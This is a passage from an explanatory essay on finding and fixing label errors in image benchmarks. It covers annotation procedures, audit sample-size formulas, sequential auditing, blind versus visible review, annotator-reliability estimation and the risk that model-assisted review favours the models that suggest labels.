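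In 108 comparisons on nine tabular datasets, labels for the items on which models disagreed were always enough to identify the most accurate model, but never the one with the best confidence ranking. Kuboyama also compared three ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence, using ten classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Finding the best measure with certainty took between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 test labels. The study treats those labels as correct and measures only how many are needed, so it is not an argument for second labels. But it shows that when confidence matters, we can't skip the images on which all the models agree, and a wrong label on one of them can change which model ranks first.

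## Designing review for a new image benchmark

A builder who only wants to know which of two models is better may do best to spend the budget on more images, as the theorem on label budgets suggests. A builder who needs an accuracy figure that people can trust, or who has no more images to label, has to find and fix wrong labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected the methods that handbooks recommend for this. Their survey is about text, but most of its advice applies equally well to images. Combined with lessons from the image studies, it suggests the following procedure:

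| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pilot that revises the class definitions | Overlapping classes and gaps in the rules | Problems in classes the pilot does not include |
| 2. Written instructions with pictures | Different readings of the same rule | Slips, and mistakes in the rules themselves |
| 3. Hidden control images with known answers | Careless or confused annotators | Errors on images harder than the controls |
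| 4. First pass, in batches | A fall in quality from one batch to the next, if someone samples each batch | Most single errors |
| 5. Audit of a random sample | Few, but it measures how many there are | Trouble confined to a few classes |
| 6. Targeted or full review | Slips and missing objects | Mistakes the reviewer would also have made and, in a targeted review, errors outside the flagged images |
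| 7. Adjudication | Errors that show up as disagreement | Images that everyone mislabels in the same way |
| 8. Publication of votes, unclear cases and numbered corrections | Errors that users notice later | Errors that nobody looks for |

Klie and colleagues also read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about 300 of which reported human annotation or checking. Of those, 41% described having someone validate the labels, 22% described a pilot, 9% described control questions, and only 18% gave an error rate. Klie labelled all the papers alone, because the scheme was too complicated to hand to anyone else, and then went through them twice more. Klie and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured how much each method improves a dataset, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an image benchmark.

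### Before and during the first pass

Klie and colleagues recommend that experts or project managers label the first pilot images, and that the intended annotators then repeat the exercise until they have no questions left. The annotators need their own round because experts may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. The pilot should include as many difficult images as possible. Even so, ReImageNet's annotators kept finding new problems during the main work, so builders should expect to revisit some early labels.

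The instructions are based on the pilot. Their pictures deserve the most effort, since pictures reduced severe errors in the surgical experiment and longer text did not. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) also recommends labels for in-between cases, so that annotators don't have to force a doubtful object into a class.

In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) used hidden controls to check crowd workers who were judging which captions fitted which COCO photographs. Each batch of 20 pairs contained 18 new pairs, one known match and one caption paired with an unrelated photograph. If a worker got either control wrong, the team checked the batch by hand. Someone answering yes or no at random would pass both controls a quarter of the time, so this method catches most careless workers within a few batches. It does little to show whether a worker can judge hard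 cases, because almost anyone can see that a caption about tennis does not fit a picture of zebras. An image benchmark also needs controls from its most confusing classes, with answers from someone who knows those classes well.

Working in batches lets the builder stop a bad first pass early. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, borrow a method called acceptance sampling from factory inspection. In one of their plans, an inspector checks 428 items from a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if more than eight are wrong. A batch with 1% errors passes at least 99% of the time, and one with 3% errors passes at most 10%. The sample hardly needs to grow for larger batches, so batches of 10,000 need fewer checks per item, but rejecting one means redoing more work. Variants that let the inspector stop early can need only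 about half as many checks as estimating the error rate.

### How many images an audit needs

After the first pass, the builder needs to know how many labels are wrong. If p is the expected error rate and d the margin of error we can accept, the usual formula for the number of randomly chosen images, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, we need 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 images. A margin of two points needs only about 460. If the benchmark has 10,000 images, about 1,540 are enough for the one-point margin, because the sample is then a good part of the total. Many audits are much smaller. With 100 images and a true rate of 5%, the margin is about four points, so we can't distinguish a very clean dataset from a rather poor one.

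The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If an auditor finds no errors in 300 images, the formula gives an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, which is far too optimistic. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Klie and colleagues recommend exact intervals, which extend this kind of calculation to any number of errors.

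They also warn against estimating the error rate from images that an algorithm has flagged, because a much higher share of these are wrong.

Even a good random sample can miss a problem in one class. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall. The rate was only 1.5% for résumés but 31% for letters, partly because many memos were labelled as letters. In a benchmark with 1,000 classes, a sample of 1,825 contains fewer than two images per class on average, so the auditor should check extra images from the classes that annotators found confusing.

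The arithmetic assumes that the auditor is always right. An auditor who misses 30% of errors and finds none in 300 images has shown only that the rate is below about 1.4%. Auditors should therefore have more time or expertise than the annotators, and two of them should check at least part of the sample independently.

### When an audit can stop

An auditor who looks at the results after every image might stop at 900 of a planned 1,825 because the interval already looks narrow enough. Stopping this way invalidates the 95% confidence level, because a lucky run can make a dataset look clean for a while. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) developed a method that lets an auditor stop at any time and keep the stated confidence level.

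Their method groups the images, for example by their current label, and predicts each group's error rate from the audit results so far. It then draws more images from large groups whose labels are hard to predict, and weights the results so the overall estimate stays unbiased. Poor predictions make the audit longer but don't invalidate it.

To decide which error rates are still possible, the method uses two imaginary bets against each candidate rate, one that it is too low and one that it is too high. If the candidate is the true rate, both bets are fair, meaning that on average they neither gain nor lose. The auditor rules out a candidate once either bet has grown to about 44 times its starting value. A fair bet has at most a one in 44 chance of ever growing that much, however long it runs, so the auditor rules out the true rate at most 4.5% of the time. The auditor can therefore check the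 range of remaining rates after every image and stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

The researchers simulated audits of datasets for which corrected labels already existed. The table shows how many images an auditor had to check to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points with 95.5% confidence. The figures for their method are medians over 100 simulated audits:

| | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | Kenyan wildlife records |
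|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, usual formula | 1,434 | 748 | 1,481 |
| Lin's method, images drawn at random | 980 | 1,539 | 814 |
| Lin's method, images chosen by group | 790 | 1,394 | 603 |

Choosing images by group saved 26% of the checks on the wildlife records, where mistakes clustered at particular camera stations, but only 9% on ReImageNet. Lin and colleagues note that their method saves little when the groups are all about equally uncertain. On ReImageNet, allowing the audit to stop at any time nearly doubled the number of checks compared with a fixed sample. This comparison favours the fixed sample, because its size is based on the true error rate, which a real auditor does not know in advance. Still, a builder who can estimate the rate reasonably well and keep to a plan would do well to choose the sample size beforehand.

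The method can also estimate other quantities that depend on the labels. The Kenyan records help set payments to landowners for protecting wildlife. The original labels implied a diversity score of 8.16, compared with 4.94 after experts checked them. Calling a cow a lion raises such a score much more than confusing two common antelopes. For a benchmark, the equivalent is to focus the audit on the labels that could change the result people care about. However, Lin and colleagues treat the experts' labels as correct, so their guarantee does not cover the auditor's mistakes.

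### Reviewing everything or a flagged fifth

If the audit finds too many errors, the builder has to decide how much to review. Suppose that 10% of the first-pass labels are wrong, and that reviewers correct 80% of the wrong labels they see and never spoil a correct one:

| After the first pass, the builder reviews | Judgements per image | Wrong labels left | Extra judgements per label corrected |
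|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 10% | none |
| A random fifth of the images | 1.2 | 8.4% | 12.5 |
| A flagged fifth that holds 70% of the errors | 1.2 | 4.4% | 3.6 |
| Every image | 2.0 | 2.0% | 12.5 |

Review should start with the flagged fifth. Then reviewing the other four fifths lowers the error rate from 4.4% to 2.0%, but takes about 33 judgements per corrected label.

Each of the assumptions behind this table could be too generous. In the audit of ten test sets, the flagged 11% of ImageNet's validation images contained only about 30% of the errors. If the flagged fifth held 40% of the errors instead of 70%, reviewing it would leave 6.8% of the labels wrong. The remaining errors are likely to be systematic ones, which classifiers tend to learn. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes a way to flag errors that relies less on what a classifier has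 learned. Its models used features of the task, the annotator and how the annotator completed the task to predict mistakes in ratings of search results, and they did considerably better than chance. An image project could record the same kind of information.

Reviewers may also correct far fewer than 80% of the errors. In the surgical experiment, even the more successful company reviews removed about a third of the severe errors. At that rate, full review leaves 6.7% of the labels wrong and reviewing only the flagged fifth leaves 7.7%, so most of the benefit of checking everything disappears.

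Reviewers sometimes change correct labels to wrong ones, and this affects full review most because reviewers see many more correct labels. If they wrongly change more than about 3% of the correct labels they see, checking every image leaves more errors than checking only the flagged fifth. A benchmark builder can cheaply measure how often reviewers change correct labels and how often they fix wrong ones by mixing images with known right and wrong labels into the review queue.

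### Blind second labels or visible ones

The 80% also depends on whether reviewers see the existing label. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, had ten pathology experts label cells in microscope images from scratch. Two weeks later, the experts corrected labels that they believed a computer had produced. The researchers had planted errors in these labels without telling anyone:

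| | From scratch | Correcting visible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easily distinguished cells with a planted wrong type: given the right type | 86% | 78% |
| Cells with a planted wrong grade, a harder task: given the right grade | 59% | 57% |
| Dividing cells missing from the visible labels: found | 26% to 66% | 18% to 41% |
| Other cells planted as "dividing": accepted as dividing | 14% to 26% | 71% to 84% |

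The ranges cover three levels of difficulty. The experts kept most of the planted "dividing" cells, though they would rarely have marked those cells themselves. Wrong labels misled them much less when they had to choose a cell's type or grade. This fits the finding from COCO that proposals influence annotators strongly for some classes and hardly at all for others.

Showing experts the labels still improved the overall result. For dividing cells, agreement with the reference labels rose from 0.43 to 0.70, and the time per image fell from 338 to 111 seconds. The displayed labels included about 80% of the true dividing cells, and about 80% of the cells they marked were correct, so the experts started with labels better than their own unaided work. A benchmark builder can't count on the same gain if the first-pass labels are no better than what the reviewers would produce alone.

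*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), a study of text, compared annotators who corrected a parser's analysis of sentences with annotators who started from scratch. Accuracy was about the same, but starting from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The annotators who saw the parser's output also agreed more with one another, so higher agreement among reviewers who can see the existing labels does not prove that the labels are better.

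The design of the task can make reviewers more or less willing to object. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. A performance bonus made no consistent difference, and people sceptical of AI found more errors. Rejecting a label should therefore take no more effort than accepting it. For example, the reviewer could reject a label with one click and somebody else could choose the new one.

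In blind second labelling, a different annotator labels the image without seeing the first label, and a third settles any disagreement. If the question is yes-or-no and the annotators are independent and each right 90% of the time, 2.8% of the final labels are wrong. Taking the majority of three labels for every image gives the same error rate, but blind second labelling needs an average of only 2.18 judgements per image. Showing reviewers the first label and asking them to correct it leaves fewer errors only if they fix more than about 72% of the wrong labels. I expect blind labelling to be worth the extra judgements for classes that people easily confuse, and visible labels to be good enough for checking outlines or obvious objects.

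### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

When several people have labelled an image, a majority vote counts them all equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method that gives more weight to reliable annotators, even when nobody knows in advance who they are. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their original problem as working out patients' true answers from conflicting records.

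The method first estimates the true labels from the votes, then estimates each annotator's accuracy by comparing their votes with those labels. The new accuracies change the weight of each vote and therefore the labels, so the method repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose annotators A, B and C answer a yes-or-no question about 100 images, with both answers equally common:

| Who disagrees with the other two | Images |
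|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| A | 13 |
| B | 21 |
| C | 21 |

Compared with the majority, A is right 87% of the time and B and C 79%. But A agrees with B on 66 images and with C on 66, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If the three make independent mistakes, the best explanation is that A is right 90% of the time and the others 70%, and repeating the two steps leads to these figures. When A disagrees with both of the others, the odds that A is right are:

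(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7)² = 1.65

This is a probability of 62%, so the method accepts A's answer on those 13 images. Across all 100 images, the method raises the expected share of correct labels from 86.8% to 90%.

The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of the probability of each answer for each true class. The matrix can show, for example, that an annotator often labels a sidewinder as a horned viper but rarely makes the opposite mistake. With 1,000 classes, each matrix has a million entries, far too many to estimate from one annotator's votes, so large benchmarks need a simpler version.

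Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, estimate a single accuracy for each annotator from images with known answers, which the hidden controls could supply. They stop collecting votes on an image once they are confident enough of its label. In a simulation with fairly accurate annotators, 15,000 votes were enough to label about 4,500 images, compared with 3,000 when the majority of five votes decided each label, at almost the same error rate. The simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so real savings may be smaller.

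The method fails when annotators share their mistakes. Suppose B and C learned the classes from the same faulty guide and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while A is still right 90% of the time. Because B and C never disagree, the method estimates their reliability at 100%. A agrees with them on about 66 images out of 100, so the method estimates A's reliability at 66%. The resulting labels are wrong on 30 images, and the method assigns complete confidence to all of them.

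*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three language models, two of them trained on much the same data. Treating the three as independent gives the opposite label from a calculation that accounts for this similarity. *JABER* (2026) describes a checking procedure that, when judges agree with an existing label, allows for the possibility that they have the same bias as well as the possibility that the label is right. Such methods can stop a builder from counting the same opinion twice, but they can't supply the right answer if nobody gave it. For images where nobody did, the builder needs an adjudicator with different knowledge, such as a zoologist for the snakes.

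Klie and colleagues found only two or three text datasets that used this kind of method, and they note that a majority vote often does nearly as well. It makes sense to try both and send the images where the two results differ to the adjudicator.

### When models help with the review

A model can flag suspicious labels or suggest new ones, but the benchmark may also test that model. Reviewing only the images on which a model disagrees with the label favours that model, as in the review of ImageNet mistakes. Letting the model suggest labels can also favour it.

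Chun and colleagues had models propose matches between captions and photographs, which people then accepted or rejected. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model made the proposals, but less so when several different models were used. The finished benchmark used five. Two of these, VSRN and PCME, ranked 11th and 14th of 25 models on COCO's original labels. On the new labels, they ranked 7th and 9th when judged by their top answer, and 2nd and 3rd when judged by a longer list of answers. CLIP, another of the five, stayed near the bottom, so a model does not always benefit from helping to make the labels. But VSRN, PCME and one other proposer were trained only on COCO's captions, so the final labels may favour the kind of match that such models find.

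Models may also miss the errors that matter, as the two vision-language models that checked ImageNet-A did. When Guo applied these two models' corrections, the best model's score changed by only 0.4 points. If a benchmark consists of images that models often misclassify, the fact that models don't flag a label is weak evidence that the label is right.

A builder can limit the review's bias toward the models that suggest labels by using suggestions from several unrelated models, preferably ones that will not appear in the ranking, and by hiding which model suggested what. The builder can also have people label a few hundred random images without seeing suggestions, then score the models on those images with both the blind labels and the reviewed ones. If the models that made suggestions score noticeably higher with the reviewed labels, and other models do not, the review has probably favoured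 the models that made suggestions.

### Votes, unclear cases and numbered corrections

Klie and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's votes along with the final labels. Users can then try another way of combining the votes, or check whether a few annotators produced most of the odd answers. The release should also mark which votes were blind, since a vote from someone who had seen the existing label is weaker evidence.

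Unclear images need their own category. The audit of document images found an error rate of 10.5%, or 11.5% if the cases its reviewers were unsure about count as errors. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the error rate depends on unclear images. Builders can leave these images out of the main score but should keep them in the dataset, because removing them makes the benchmark easier without anyone noticing.

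Users will find more errors after the release. Each set of corrections should have a version number and a list of the changed images, with the old label, the new label, the reason for the change and how the error was found. Earlier versions should remain available, and papers should state which one they used. The changes between two releases of ReImageNet, for example, were large enough to reverse the order of two models less than a point apart if their teams used different releases. Maintainers can avoid such mistakes by storing the models' answers and rescoring them all with each new version.

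Requests for corrections will mostly come from people whose model was marked wrong. Maintainers who act only on these requests will gradually bias the labels in favour of the models with the most active developers. To counter this, they can check a new random sample of images before releasing each version, including images on which every model agrees with the label.
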